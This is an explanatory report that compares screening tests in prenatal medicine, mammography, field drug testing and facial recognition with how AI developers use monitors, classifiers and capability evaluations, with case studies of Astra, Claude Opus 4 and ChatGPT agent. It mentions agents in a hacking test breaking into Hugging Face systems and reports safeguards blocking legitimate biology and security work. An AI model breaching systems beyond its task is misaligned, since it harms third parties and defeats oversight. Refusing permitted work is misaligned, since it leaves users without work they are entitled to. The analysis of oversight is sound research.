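AI developers have no fixed third test to settle conflicts between a screen and a closer assessment. OpenAI leaves them to the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, and Google may resolve them in favour of the closer assessment by moving the alert threshold. The later study of the Active Site participants' transcripts and notebooks worked somewhat like a third test, but nobody had committed in advance to doing it.

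A third check is more practical for single outputs, and OpenAI used one when its fact-checking grader disagreed with human reviewers. A developer could do this routinely for safety by having someone with more time and better tools recheck a sample of the transcripts that reviewers cleared.

### Prenatal screening: one test at different base rates

A prenatal blood test analyses fragments of DNA in a pregnant woman's blood to estimate the risk that the fetus has a genetic abnormality. If the result is positive, doctors need to confirm it by testing cells from the placenta or from the fluid around the fetus. Collecting these cells carries a small risk of miscarriage, so it would make little sense to do it for everyone, and doctors use the blood test as a screen.

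In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* that some women had ended pregnancies based on the screening blood test alone. It also knew of cases in which a fetus screened positive but a later diagnostic test found it was healthy. Many laboratories had advertised the tests as "reliable" and "highly accurate", but the FDA had not reviewed any of the tests.

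In the published studies that the FDA reviewed, the share of positive results that were correct varied widely by disorder. It was about 90% for Down syndrome, but only about 2% to 30% for disorders caused by a microdeletion (a small missing piece of a chromosome). DiGeorge syndrome was at the top of that range, so about seven in ten positive results for it were false.

The FDA attributes much of this difference to rarity. Suppose a test has 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity for every condition. About 91% of positive results are correct for a condition that affects one fetus in 100, but only about 20% are correct for a condition that affects one in 4,000. In 100,000 pregnancies, the test would correctly flag about 25 fetuses with the rarer condition and wrongly flag about 100 without it.

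The calculation can also be run backwards, from predictive values to relative rarity. A positive predictive value of 90% for Down syndrome means nine true positives for every false positive, while 30% for DiGeorge syndrome means three true positives for every seven false ones. The odds that a positive result is correct are therefore 21 times higher for Down syndrome. If the test were equally sensitive and specific for both disorders, DiGeorge syndrome would have to be about 21 times rarer among the women tested to explain the gap. In practice, the error rates also differ between conditions, so rarity may not explain all of it.

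An advertisement that calls a test for a rare disorder highly accurate can therefore be true and still mislead. The studies found negative predictive values above 99.9%, but if a disorder affects one fetus in 4,000, a laboratory that reported every fetus as unaffected would reach 99.975%.

Adding rare disorders to a test also adds false alarms. If a laboratory tests for 30 disorders and each test wrongly flags one healthy fetus in 1,000, about 3% of healthy fetuses will receive at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

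Some false alarms occur even when the test measures the DNA correctly, because the abnormal DNA may be present in the placenta but not in the fetus. A benchmark can mislead similarly when it accurately measures a proxy skill that a model's users can't turn into a real attack.

Regulation has changed little since the warning. The FDA had long chosen not to enforce most of its requirements for tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out that policy, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Medical advice has changed more. In 2022 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists did not recommend the blood test for microdeletions. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has since conditionally recommended offering it for DiGeorge syndrome. A positive result still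 requires a diagnostic test.

### Reporting what a flag means

The AI counterpart would be a safety report that gives each monitor's positive predictive value for each kind of harm, based on how often that harm occurs in real use. Only part of this exists. OpenAI has published the precision of three GPT-5 monitors, but at least two of the figures don't show how often a flag is right in ordinary use.

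Positive predictive value would be one of the easier gaps to fill. A developer can measure it from a random sample of flags, without finding the cases the screening test missed. Reviewing 200 flags for one kind of harm, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours.

But the figure would go out of date faster than it does in medicine. The rate of Down syndrome pregnancies is fairly predictable for women of a given age, while the rate of attempts to misuse a model can jump when a new jailbreak circulates or a more capable model attracts different users. The developer would therefore have to repeat the measurement.

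### Mammography: following up the negatives

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial tested whether using AI to set how many radiologists read each scan could reduce their workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI or to the usual two readings.

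In the procedure described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score and, on scans that scored 8 or more, the suspicious areas the AI had marked. The radiologists made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for further tests, and the AI never cleared a scan by itself.

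The detection and workload results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The later follow-up results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
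|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks on the scans together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

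Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen, either before the next one or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Counting them lets researchers estimate sensitivity. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Sensitivity is therefore 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262/(262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. Counting only the cancers found at screening would have given both groups an apparent sensitivity of 100%, the extreme form of verification bias.

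Even with two radiologists reading every scan, they missed about a quarter of the cancers that were eventually found. If the researchers had treated the radiologists' joint judgment as the truth, they would have counted the 93 women with missed cancers as healthy. AI developers do something similar when they use careful human reading as the reference standard for transcripts.

Earlier studies of the same AI system show how much the choice of reference standard can matter. Lång and colleagues cite findings that 87–90% of cancers detected at screening had the top risk score, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Testing the AI only on cancers that radiologists had found would therefore have greatly overstated its ability to find the ones they missed.

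### How strong the Swedish result is

The trial mainly aimed to check that fewer readings did not lead to many more misses. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore met the standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend setting a limit in advance for uplift trials. Testing against the limit in this trial required about 100,000 participants.

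Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so the improvement in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Some of the extra cancers might have caused symptoms only after the follow-up ended, and others might never have caused any. Chance could also explain part of the gap. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. This is evidence of earlier detection rather than unnecessary diagnosis, but it isn't conclusive.

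The results might also differ elsewhere. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares the trial with two other prospective studies that used AI differently. One found 4% more cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the other found 13.8% more when AI assisted a single radiologist. The review calculates a combined figure but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

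### What would count as an interval case in AI?

A developer could copy the first half of the Swedish trial fairly easily by randomly assigning transcripts to either the usual screen or full review by experts, then comparing how many harmful ones each method found. Copying the second half would be much harder. Cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, whatever the screen found, and Swedish doctors' diagnoses go into a cancer registry. But a person who gets harmful instructions from a model has a strong reason to hide it, and no comparable registry links later harm to the conversations that contributed to it.

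No developer appears to have published a follow-up study of this kind. A developer could do a partial version by starting with harm discovered through a police investigation, a victim's complaint or another company's warning, then checking whether its screen had missed the conversations involved. These cases would be a biased sample, because some kinds of harm are much easier to discover than others. The developer could use them to identify kinds of conversations its screen misses, but not to estimate the miss rate reliably.

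Reviewing earlier tests can also help distinguish a missed danger from a new one. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which the previous mammogram showed highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of interval cancers. The other cancers may have been invisible or absent then. If someone misuses a model that passed its tests, the developer could similarly retest the original version to find out whether the ability was already there or came from later fine-tuning or new tools.

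For whole models, developers can check for false negatives without waiting for harm by retesting older models with better elicitation and counting how many earlier negatives no longer hold. In a small example, OpenAI retested ChatGPT agent and overturned an earlier failure on a simulated cyberattack.

The Swedish researchers also planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could test newer AI systems on them against the known outcomes. Where privacy rules allow, a developer could similarly store a random sample of the transcripts that its current judge passed and run each new judge on them. People would still need to review the cases that the new judge flags, and any harm that both judges miss would stay hidden.

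## What does forensic science show about treating a screen as proof?

American courts often convict people of drug possession without the kind of confirmatory test that doctors usually order before treating a patient who screens positive. The roadside drug test is only a screen, and few courts accept it as proof at trial, but most defendants plead guilty long before then.

### How a roadside test and a laboratory test work

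A police officer using a typical kit drops a little of a suspicious substance into a pouch or vial of chemicals and watches for a colour change. One common test for cocaine uses cobalt thiocyanate, a pink liquid that turns blue when it touches the drug. ProPublica's *Busted* (2016), an investigation of these kits, reports that more than 80 other compounds turn it blue, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners. Cold slows the reaction, and flashing police lights make the colour hard to judge. Deputies in one Florida county produced 15 false positives for methamphetamine in seven months because they had misunderstood which colours counted as positive.

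A laboratory usually checks the roadside result by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry. The gas chromatograph vaporises the sample and separates its compounds. The mass spectrometer then uses electrons to break each compound apart, and the chemist compares the pattern of fragments with those of known drugs. A cleaning product that turns the roadside test blue breaks into different fragments from cocaine, so the chemist can identify the false positive.

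Forensic toxicologists, who look for drugs and poisons in the body, have a rule that a screen should be confirmed with a different kind of test. The US Department of Justice says confirmation should, whenever possible, use "a second technique based upon a different chemical principle". Louisiana Administrative Code's *Analytical Procedures* requires the second test to use a different physical or chemical principle and to be more specific than the screen. Repeating the colour test would catch an officer's mistake but not a false positive caused by a household cleaner, which would turn the liquid blue every time.

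The Department of Justice also says that if one common type of drug screen is positive and too little of the sample remains to confirm it, the examiner may report the result as "inconclusive". An unconfirmed positive therefore doesn't count as a finding, even when a second test is impossible.

AI developers can only loosely follow the rule that a confirmatory test should work on a different principle from the screen, because they have no equivalent of a mass spectrometer for deciding whether a transcript is harmful. But if a judge flags an AI agent for deleting files, someone can check whether the files are gone, which is a better second test than asking another judge to read the same transcript.

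### How often the screen decides the case

In *Guilty until Proven Innocent*, Miller, Heaton and Sturges (2023) made the first national estimate of how much police rely on colour-based field drug tests. The study came from the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania and was partly funded by a group that campaigns on the issue. Of the 82 police agencies that gave usable replies, about three-quarters said they used field tests. Across agencies, including those without field tests but excluding those with more advanced devices, police used colour tests in an average of about half of drug arrests. With roughly 1.55 million drug arrests a year, that comes to about 773,000 tests.

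The team also surveyed prosecutors' offices. All 18 that replied required a laboratory test before a trial, but 16 let defendants plead guilty without one. The sample is small, though an earlier study of ten jurisdictions found much the same. In a federal survey of 146 drug laboratories, 46% did not analyse some of the samples they had received because the defendant had already pleaded guilty.

Nobody has measured nationally how often a positive field test is wrong. To estimate the harm, Miller and colleagues instead used the share of all suspected drugs sent to laboratories that turned out to contain no illegal drug. Seven sources gave figures from 1.3% to 6.6%, with an average of 3.7%. Applying that average to 773,000 tests gives about 28,800 people wrongly implicated by a field test each year.

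This figure could be too high or too low. The 3.7% includes samples that no officer had field-tested, and those may be more likely to be harmless. Many samples never reach a laboratory, so those that do may not be typical. The calculation also treats every field test as positive, although some are negative.

The team calls these wrongful arrests, but the tests did not necessarily cause the arrests. Among agencies that use the kits, 60% said officers typically test after arresting or citing someone and before charging them, and only 24% said they test first. So in many cases the kit probably supported the charge rather than the arrest.

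Miller and colleagues also suggest that there may be more wrongful convictions for drugs than for all other crimes combined. This claim is much less secure because they assume that 90% of wrongly implicated people are convicted, although laboratories clear some of them in time. They also compare an estimate of all wrongful drug convictions with only the known exonerations for other crimes, most of which nobody has investigated so thoroughly.

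### Why a 3.7% error rate can hide a poor test

Even if 3.7% were exactly right, it would be the share of positive results that are wrong, not the share of harmless substances the test wrongly flags. Police mostly test things they already suspect, so the base rate is high, and even a test that often flags harmless substances can have a low share of wrong positives.

Suppose officers test 1,000 substances, 900 of which are illegal drugs, with a kit that has 95% sensitivity and only 70% specificity. The kit flags 855 of the drugs and 30 of the 100 harmless substances. Only 3.4% of its positive results are wrong, but an innocent person has a 30% chance of a false positive when an officer tests their powder.

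This is partly why published "false positive rates" vary widely. In an audit in Savannah, Georgia, the laboratory found no drug in 6 of 39 substances that had tested positive (15%). In Massachusetts prisons, 38% of positive tests for synthetic cannabinoids in one year were wrong. The prison figure might be higher because the test was worse, the base rate was lower, or both.

### Harris County: the results that came after the pleas

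The police laboratory in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, tested drug evidence even after a defendant had pleaded guilty. Its manager thought the lab's job was to identify the substance, whether or not a court still needed the result. The work took months or years, and the lab emailed the results to the district attorney's office.

In 2014, after a call from a newspaper reporter, a prosecutor named Inger Chandler opened the inbox and found hundreds of these messages. It was unclear whether anyone had ever followed them up. ProPublica counted 251 cases between 2004 and 2015 in which people had pleaded guilty and the laboratory then found no controlled substance. (The ABA Journal gives 298, from the district attorney's own audit.)

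One of these defendants was Amy Albritton, whom Houston police arrested in August 2010 after a white crumb from the floor of her car turned the test blue. Her court-appointed lawyer told her that she could take a 45-day jail sentence or risk two years in prison, and she pleaded guilty within 48 hours. She served 21 days and lost her job and home. Six months after the arrest, a chemist found that the crumb contained no drug. The district attorney's office did not write to her until July 2014, and the letter went to an old address. She learned the result when ProPublica's reporters phoned her the following year.

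A faster laboratory would not necessarily have helped. The National Registry of Exonerations describes the case of Harold Monroe, whom Houston police arrested on 7 April 2014. He pleaded guilty on 10 April and received 90 days in jail. On 16 April, when most of his sentence would still have remained, the laboratory found no drug, but nobody acted on its report for months.

ProPublica examined 212 of the Houston police cases in detail. All 212 defendants had made plea bargains, and 93% went to jail or prison. Their median time from arrest to plea was four days, compared with 22 days for people whose samples did contain drugs but of a different type or weight than charged. ProPublica concludes that innocent people often plead guilty faster. That may be true, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because an innocent person who waited for the laboratory test would have had the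 charge dropped and would not be among the 212.

Harris County later cleared many of these defendants. Texas Tribune's *Fewer exonerations in Texas' Harris County drove national rate lower too* (2018) reports 48 drug exonerations there in 2016 and ten in 2017. The county's large share of the national total does not mean that its police made more mistakes, because its laboratory tested the evidence after guilty pleas and most other laboratories did not. This is another case of verification bias.

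### Why the second test never happens

All these places had a confirmatory test that worked well, but it failed to protect people because the event that triggered it came after the decision. Under the City of San Diego's *Seized Drug Manual* (2025), for example, the police laboratory treats a court subpoena as its notice to confirm a drug's identity for trial. If the defendant pleads guilty first, that notice may never arrive.

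Prosecutors can also use the lack of a laboratory test as leverage. Miller and colleagues describe one jurisdiction where people arrested with less than three grams could plead guilty to a misdemeanour based on the field test alone. If they refused, the prosecutor charged them with a felony and only then sent the substance to the laboratory. An innocent person had to risk a much worse sentence to get the test that would clear them.

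Officers also have little chance to learn of the kit's errors, because laboratories rarely tell them about false positives. When a vial turns blue and the defendant later pleads guilty, the officer has good reason to think the kit is reliable. The plea looks like independent confirmation, but the defendant may have pleaded guilty only because of the kit's result.

An AI developer could create the same arrangement without intending to. If it closes accounts whenever a classifier flags them, and a person reads the conversation only when the user appeals, a case gets reviewed only if the user persists, however strong or weak the evidence is. A low number of successful appeals would then be poor evidence of how often the classifier is wrong. The developer could avoid this by having a person review every flagged conversation right away and recording the result even if the user has left.

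### What courts and legislatures have changed

In 1974 the US National Bureau of Standards warned against using field drug test kits as the only evidence that a substance was a drug, and the Department of Justice took a similar position in 1978. Most courts keep the results out of trials, but some admit them. Georgia's Court of Appeals ruled in 2006 that a trial does not require laboratory confirmation, and in 2010 that a field test was enough to support a cocaine conviction. Courts in Indiana and New Mexico have required prosecutors to first show that the test is scientifically reliable.

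These rulings mostly concern trials, so they do little for someone who pleads guilty. Texas's highest criminal court did overturn Albritton's conviction in 2016, although she had pleaded guilty. The trial court had concluded that her plea was "unknowing and involuntary" because she did not know the laboratory result. That remedy helps only if a laboratory tests the evidence and someone locates the defendant.

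The strictest rules have come from local prosecutors. In 2015, Harris County's district attorney banned plea deals for drug possession until the laboratory had reported its results. Dismissals rose by 31%, mainly because laboratory results were clearing defendants. Prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, reviewed their cases and found five wrongful convictions, according to ProPublica's *Prosecutors in Portland Change Policy on Drug Convictions*. They now require laboratory confirmation for a plea to stand.

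In March 2026, Colorado passed a law restricting arrests based on colour tests, which police use in the field to screen for drugs. The Gazette's *Colorado becomes first state to ban arrests solely based on field drug test results* (2026) reports that about 300 people a year were arrested there because of the tests. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1020*, an officer who has used a colour test must issue a summons instead of making an arrest if the only suspected offence is low-level possession. Before accepting a plea to a possession charge, including some felonies, the judge must warn the defendant that the tests can give false positives and that the defendant can ask for a laboratory test.

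The Colorado law does not require confirmation, so a defendant can still plead guilty on the field test alone. The summons may matter more than the warning, because someone waiting at home for a laboratory result has much less reason to plead guilty than someone waiting in jail.

Miller and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which every guilty plea would depend on a laboratory test and the defendant could withdraw the plea if the test found no drug. They would not let defendants waive the test, because prosecutors could then offer shorter sentences in exchange for a waiver. Defendants could still plead quickly and the second test would be automatic, but a person could still spend days in jail before the result arrived.

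### The case for field tests

A screen that gives false alarms can still be worth using. Brown (2021), in *Presumptive Tests vs Confirmatory Tests in Drug Evidence Testing & Analytical Chemistry*, points out that a negative result quickly rules out the need for more expensive tests. Drug test kits cost about $2 each, so police can test almost anything, and an officer who sees no colour change has a reason to let someone go at the roadside. Miller and colleagues warn that errors might increase if officers relied on their own judgement instead of the kits.

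Waiting for a laboratory report can also harm defendants. After the 2015 rule in Harris County, reports took about two weeks, and defendants typically waited three weeks to see a judge. Someone jailed that long can lose a job or a home, including someone who would have preferred to plead guilty and leave.

It is unclear how many innocent people are released because of the kits. Two agencies that had stopped using them told Miller and colleagues that the tests were an unnecessary expense because officers arrested and charged suspects whatever the result. Most of the other agencies test after the arrest, so a negative result can prevent a charge but not the arrest.

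Police also have options besides a $2 kit or a long wait for laboratory results. Handheld Raman spectrometers, which identify a substance from how it scatters light, can cost more than $20,000 each, but a federal review found their cost over time comparable to that of single-use kits. San Diego's laboratory aims to finish its own preliminary tests within one business day. Field tests are justified when police use them to release people or to decide what to send to a laboratory. They are not justified as grounds for a conviction, because by then there has been time for a better test.

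### Facial recognition: a second test that repeats the first

Facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests even when police ran a second test. The software compares a face from security footage with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. Police forces commonly describe a match as a lead that an officer must support with other evidence.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. As the New York Times reported that June, facial recognition software had matched a poor-quality still to his driving licence photograph. The report on the match stated that the match was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then put the licence photograph in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. He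 spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up and the software both tested whether Williams resembled the man in the footage, so the line-up was not an independent check. The software had searched a huge database for someone who looked like that man. The other five people in a line-up need only fit a general description, so an innocent lookalike is likely to stand out.

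Suppose half of all matches are wrong, and a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time. If the witness picks a wrongly matched person one time in six, as someone guessing at random would, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 83%. If the witness picks a wrongly matched person 60% of the time because of their resemblance to the culprit, a pick raises it only to 57%, so the detective learns almost nothing from the second test.

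A witness who met the criminal can make the same mistake. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after facial recognition matched her and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped that case too.

Williams sued. Under a June 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime, such as a phone's location or a fingerprint. This is close to the toxicologists' rule, because a phone's location does not depend on what its owner looks like.

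### When the laboratory is at fault

A rule that requires confirmation also depends on honest laboratories. ProPublica reports that the Houston laboratory that cleared Albritton had lost blood samples and that its employees had tampered with or falsified evidence. The worst known failure of this kind happened in Massachusetts.

Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. She admitted that she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them and reported results for all of them. At least a few times, she added a drug to a sample to turn a negative result into a positive one. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a prison sentence of three to five years. In 2017 the state's highest court approved the dismissal of more than 21,000 drug cases.

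In the laboratory's two-stage procedure, one chemist ran preliminary tests and prepared the material, and a second analysed it by mass spectrometry. This satisfied the different-principle rule but did not protect against tampering by the first chemist. The second chemist could do the analysis correctly and still report a drug that Dookhan had added to the sample. An AI developer takes a similar risk if its human reviewers read only a summary written by the judge that raised the flag, because they can assess the summary correctly without seeing what the judge left out.

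A second Massachusetts chemist, Sonja Farak, stole drugs from the state laboratory in Amherst for years and worked under their influence. Some came from the laboratory's standards, the known samples used for comparison. In 2018 the state's highest court ordered the dismissal of convictions that relied on her work. The order also covered cases that other Amherst chemists had tested from 2009 until her arrest in January 2013, because the court could no longer trust the laboratory as a whole.

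Defendants had a legal way to challenge such results. In 2009, in another Massachusetts case, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not submit a chemist's certificate at trial without giving the defendant a chance to question the chemist. But people who plead guilty give up that chance, so few defendants questioned Dookhan or Farak.

Cross-examination would not reliably have exposed the falsified results anyway, since a chemist who falsifies results can also lie about them. Colleagues had noticed that Dookhan processed far more samples than anyone else, but managers were slow to act. Miller and colleagues recommend regular blind audits of field tests, and a laboratory can audit its chemists in a similar way by mixing samples of known content into their ordinary work. A chemist who reports results without testing will eventually report a drug in a sample known to contain none.

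## What has happened when AI developers acted on screening results?

An AI developer can act provisionally on a screening result by taking steps it can reverse, such as restricting access to a model, while it keeps testing. It can also draw a conclusion from the result, treating the screen as having settled whether the model is dangerous. Similarly, a police officer who sends a suspicious powder to a laboratory is acting provisionally on a field test, while a court that accepts a guilty plea based on the same test is drawing a conclusion from it.

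Since 2025, developers have mostly acted provisionally on worrying results. They have been readier to treat reassuring results as conclusions.

### Astra: acting before the answer was in

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

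OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for a firm answer. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Axios reported that, according to a White House official, the company had also told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

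Some of the disruption that summer came from an incident that preceded the Astra result and did not involve Astra. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success.

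### Why a perfect score was not enough

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This was the most striking benchmark result, but also one of the hardest to interpret, because the test allows five attempts at each flaw. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a single attempt that makes the program run the attacker's code earns full marks for that flaw. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would therefore have about a 27% chance of a perfect score.

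OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to attack the program. An attacker could use remembered flaws against outdated software, but the Critical threshold concerns unpublished flaws.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-day flaws, which are better evidence than the score because Astra could not have learned about them from published reports.

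The new test made contamination a much less likely explanation, but it covered only one piece of software. To get broader evidence, OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper agents it could direct).

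Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. An automated scorer might have recorded the first attack as a success against a fully protected browser. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the machine.

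On 1 September, 25 days after the provisional judgement, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

### What the outside evaluator found

OpenAI also had the security company Irregular test Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table groups the success rates by the difficulty Irregular predicted.

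| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra found zero-day flaws in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. In a separate test, it succeeded at least once in 9 out of 10 long attack scenarios. But it was no better than its predecessor at evading detection (52% against 51%), and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser attack worked with the sandbox switched off, so in ordinary use an attacker would also have needed a way to escape it.

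The failures on the Elite challenges are weak evidence of a limit on Astra's ability. A model that fails all seven could still have a true success rate of up to about 35% on such challenges. Astra also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for the model.

Irregular's conclusion about hardened targets is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's, since OpenAI reports successful attacks on two hardened targets. The two organisations may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and help. Both withhold the details needed to compare the tests, because some of the flaws may still be exploitable.

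OpenAI's two successes are stronger evidence than any failure about whether Astra can do this at all, because a failure may only reflect how hard the testers tried. But two successes don't establish that Astra can do it against "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability would carry over to other targets. The flaws that Irregular found in several unrelated products make that judgement reasonable.

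### A rule that was not ready

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. Before 1 September it had not found that the model was Critical, so the rule did not clearly apply. By the time it did, it had judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

In the same document, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to decide what a Critical model required while already developing one. Its provisional controls gave it time to do that without running the model under weaker security.

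OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company extended misalignment monitoring, which looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, to all outside use of Astra with tools (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

### Safeguards without confirmation

In two earlier cases, developers added safeguards without ever establishing that the model needed them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had. The protections were mainly meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* states that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model required them, but had ruled out the need for the next level up. The company promised to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the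 model turned out not to need them.

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as "High" in biology and chemistry. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do so.

OpenAI had run confirmatory tests, but the results were mixed. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the system that rarely refused. They found it close to expert level at answering questions, but weaker at tasks that required tools. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. A beginner would still need laboratory skills, and some of the system's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. A separate team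 from SecureBio found that the system did about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on most tasks and better on those that required searching many sources.

More work of the same kind might not have settled the matter, because the experts were only estimating what a novice could do.

### The argument for precaution

OpenAI's main argument was that ChatGPT agent could have crossed the High threshold without a large jump in any single release. OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better.

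Anthropic gave a more practical reason: starting early allowed it to develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had begun work on the protections to prepare for future models, although Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its most recent model, did not require them.

The size of the possible harm also matters. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, a year of safeguards costs $30 million, and the catastrophe they are meant to prevent would do $200 billion of damage. The safeguards are worth their cost if they lower a dangerous model's chance of causing the catastrophe that year by as little as 0.15 percentage points. The figures in this example are invented, but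 a wide range of others would give a similar result.

People outside the companies have mostly welcomed the approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* lists OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent among practices that other developers should copy. One OpenAI researcher said that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not say for sure that it was dangerous (Fortune, 2025).

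### What it costs legitimate users

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. Astra refused about 2.2% of the harmless biology prompts in OpenAI's test, twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers only the model's own refusals, and separate monitors can block more prompts.

Safeguards block much more legitimate work in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Defenders often write a harmless demonstration attack to find out whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. For simulated attacks meant to test a system's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

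Other users can lose work too. OpenAI warned that its monitors might pause or stop tasks unrelated to security, especially long-running ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that a ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

OpenAI can justify these burdens for Astra with evidence that the model is dangerous. The justification is weaker for a model that may not be dangerous, and weaker still if the developer stops trying to find out.

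### Did confirmation ever follow?

In most cases it apparently did not.

| Model | Danger | Developer's view when it added safeguards | Later finding about that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not yet determined | None apparent |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | No definitive evidence | None apparent |
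| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyberattacks, High | Could not rule it out | None apparent |
| Astra, August 2026 | Cyberattacks, Critical | Could not rule it out | Threshold met |

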